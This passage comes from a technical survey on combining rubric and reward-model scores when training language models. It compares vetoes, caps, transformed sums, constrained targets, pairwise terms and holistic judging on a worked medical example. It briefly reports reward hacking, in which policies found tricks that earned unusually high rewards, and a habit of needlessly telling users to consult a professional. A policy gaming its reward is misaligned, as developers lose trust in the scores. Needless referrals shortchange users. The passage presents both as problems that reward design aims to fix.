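Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful, especially when there are many vetoes. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with this problem, which checks each spreadsheet against more than a hundred criteria. If a judge wrongly rejected just 1% of the criteria that were met, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all of 110 criteria only 33% of the time. The benchmark therefore requires the final figures to be correct, which a program can check, but allows a few violations of other criteria. A training reward could do the same by reserving vetoes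 for criteria that the judge can check reliably.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) combines vetoes with saturation, which reduces the reward for improving a component further once its score is high enough. In the example, a developer could treat the three background criteria as one component and cap it at 20 points. A would then score 40 and B would score 55. Beyond the cap, the policy gets no more reward for adding background, even when a user would find it helpful.

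Their vetoes include a rubric against reward hacking. After early training runs, the researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards, identified the tricks behind them, and wrote the rubric to catch those tricks in later runs. They report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

Their full system raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, from 65.3 to 70.5. The system also included more than 10,000 rubrics, filtered data and two stages of training, so the improvement can't be credited to the vetoes or the saturation alone.

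### Transforming scores before adding them

Another way to limit compensation is to change the scale of each score so that doing badly costs more than doing very well can earn. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied this to separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each quality, they chose a reference answer that was good enough and calculated

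u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward of the answer and r_ref that of the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum of the u's is the logarithm of the chance that the answer beats the reference on every quality, provided that the separate judgments are independent.

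The researchers give an example with two answers. The first has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training on that sum favors neither. But the first answer has an 81% chance of beating both references, while the second has a 45% chance. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed sum would therefore raise the probability of the first answer 1.8 times as much as that of the second.

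Suppose one reward model scores how the chest-pain answers handle the emergency and another scores how informative they are. A has a 10% chance of beating the reference on emergency handling and a 95% chance on informativeness, while B has 80% and 30%. The raw scores sum to 0.75 for A and 0.54 for B, so A wins. After the transformation, B wins because it has a 24% chance of beating the reference on both, compared with 9.5% for A.

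The log-sigmoid needs a reference because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt. When the researchers left the reference out, the results were worse than with raw rewards. When a policy trains on harmlessness alone, a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" can serve as the reference. For helpfulness, the researchers had the starting policy write 64 answers to each prompt and used them to train a model that estimates a high reward for that prompt. The references also replace the weights, because a lower reference for one quality makes its term level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others.

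In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed sum produced more answers that were above average on both qualities than the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. This held for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The policy also relied less on writing lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that the raw rewards encouraged. The main measure of success was improvement on both qualities, which is what the transformed sum is designed to reward.

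The researchers acknowledge that separate scores cannot in general show whether an answer is good on all counts, because that may depend on interactions, so they assume independence. The result is still a sum of curves, so it can favour balanced answers but can't reward confidence in right answers while penalising it in wrong ones.

### Targets in place of weights

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each component a target instead of a fixed weight. They observe that past a certain point, higher scores from a component reward model no longer mean better answers. Training should therefore bring the policy's average score on each component to that point and no further.

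*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version that stays as close as possible to the starting policy while reaching the target. With several components, the quantity to maximise can be written as

−KL + μ₁(average s₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(average s₂ − θ₂) + …

where each θ is a target and each μ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight on a component rises while its average is below the target and falls once the average goes above it.

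Suppose the policy is above its target for background but below its target for handling emergencies, and the weight on background has fallen to zero. A then earns only the 20 points for helping while waiting, and B earns 55. If the policy later became too brief, the weight on background would rise again.

One way to find the targets is to train a policy on the reward model without a KL penalty and see where a trusted measure of quality stops improving, which requires applying that measure repeatedly. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a search that finds the targets during a single run. They found that correlation between components strongly affects where quality stops improving, so a target that suits one component alone may not suit it in combination with others.

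Because the weights change, an auditor needs a record of them over the whole run. At any moment the reward is still a weighted sum, so it can't make one component's value depend on another within the same answer. The targets also apply to averages, so a policy could meet them by giving some users only background and others only emergency advice.

### Terms for pairs of components

The most direct way to include interactions is to add a term for each pair:

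R = f₁(s₁) + … + fₖ(sₖ) + f₁₂(s₁, s₂) + f₁₃(s₁, s₃) + …

In the example, the advice on helping while waiting could earn 20 points when it appears with the ambulance instruction and nothing by itself. A would then get 45 points and B 55. A pairwise term can also subtract points for a combination, so a single confidence item can raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. A prerequisite graph would have to list confidence twice to do this.

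GEAR is partly a model of this kind. When a component has one parent and that parent has none, the component's adjusted score is λpᵢ + (1 − λ)pᵢpⱼ, which is an ordinary term plus a pairwise term. In GEAR, a language model chooses the pair and the researchers set λ, whereas a fitted model would learn both from data.

Pairwise terms are difficult to learn because there are so many pairs. ArmoRM's nineteen heads form 171 pairs, a rubric with thirty criteria has 435, and the 89 constitution items that Gaebler and colleagues used have 3,916. A person can read the term for one pair as a heat map, with one component on each axis and colour showing the contribution. But each of ArmoRM's nineteen components belongs to eighteen pairs, so understanding one component's effect could require a curve and eighteen heat maps.

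Researchers therefore try to keep only a few pairs. A standard method, FAST, ranks pairs by how much each would reduce the error left by the additive model. Kishimoto and colleagues fix the number of pairs in advance and learn which ones to use during training. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fit a large opaque model to the data, find the interactions it relies on most often, and add those to a readable model (*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*). Across 79 small datasets, their selections generally led to better predictions than FAST's, especially when the model was limited to a few interactions.

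The pairs help much more on some datasets than on others. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) compare many models on six datasets. On housing data, the best standard additive model had an error of 0.558, the best model with pairs 0.476, and the best unrestricted model 0.443. On income data, pairs made almost no difference, with scores of 0.927 and 0.928 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

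Their own model keeps one contribution per component but lets it vary with the other components, within limits a person can inspect. Its error on the housing data was 0.451, close to that of the unrestricted model. The reader sees a band of possible contributions instead of a single curve, and needs to look inside a gate to see why a contribution is high or low in a particular case.

These experiments used tabular data rather than answers from language models. Huang and colleagues list pairwise interactions as one option in their rubric system, but describe them only in general terms. No one appears to have published a reward model for language models that learns pairwise terms between named components from human preferences. Hotel ratings and peer reviews suggest that such terms might reduce error, but a developer would need enough examples of the rare combinations to estimate the terms.

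### One score for the whole answer

With implicit aggregation, the holistic scoring described earlier, no one has to specify groups, arrows or pairs. The judge gives each response a single score, perhaps 2 out of 10 for A because of the missing ambulance and 7 for B. In the medical experiments, implicit aggregation did about as well as ProRubric on appropriateness.

The combined score doesn't show how the answer earned it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that only choose the better of two answers. Verdicts on separate criteria are enough to work out which answer has the higher total, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. For example, it doesn't show whether the preferred answer had the right result, good reasoning or both.

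Without separate verdicts, a developer also can't measure which criteria a policy is exploiting, randomly drop criteria during training, or use a program to check the ones with definite answers. Asking the judge for separate verdicts alongside its overall score would help only partly, because those verdicts may not explain the score.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that separate criteria also help the policy learn, because it gets partial credit for each one. That argument is strongest against a reward that is either 0 or 1. A score out of ten also allows partial credit, and in the medical experiments the holistic score produced higher coverage than the sum.

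### The two answers under each rule

The table gives points out of 100. For the transformed sum, the figure is the percentage chance of beating both references.

| Rule | A | B | Dependence it can express | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 65 | 55 | None | Easy criteria can make up for a vital one |
| Groups | 45 | 55 | Criteria count only together | One verdict per group |
| Groups with a failure clause | 0 | 55 | A named fault cancels a group | Someone has to foresee the fault |
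| Prerequisite graph | 49 | 55 | A criterion counts for less without another | Wrong or missing arrows |
| Veto | 0 | 55 | One failure cancels everything | No signal when every answer fails |
| Cap on background | 40 | 55 | Extra credit in one area stops counting | No reward for useful detail above the cap |
| Transformed sum | 9.5 | 24 | A high score can't fully offset a low one | Needs a reference for each prompt |
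| Targets | 20 | 55 | Weights depend on the policy's averages | Weights change during training |
| Pairwise term | 45 | 55 | Any interaction between two chosen components | Many possible pairs to fit and read |
| Holistic score | 20 | 70 | Anything the judge takes into account | No record of which criteria counted |
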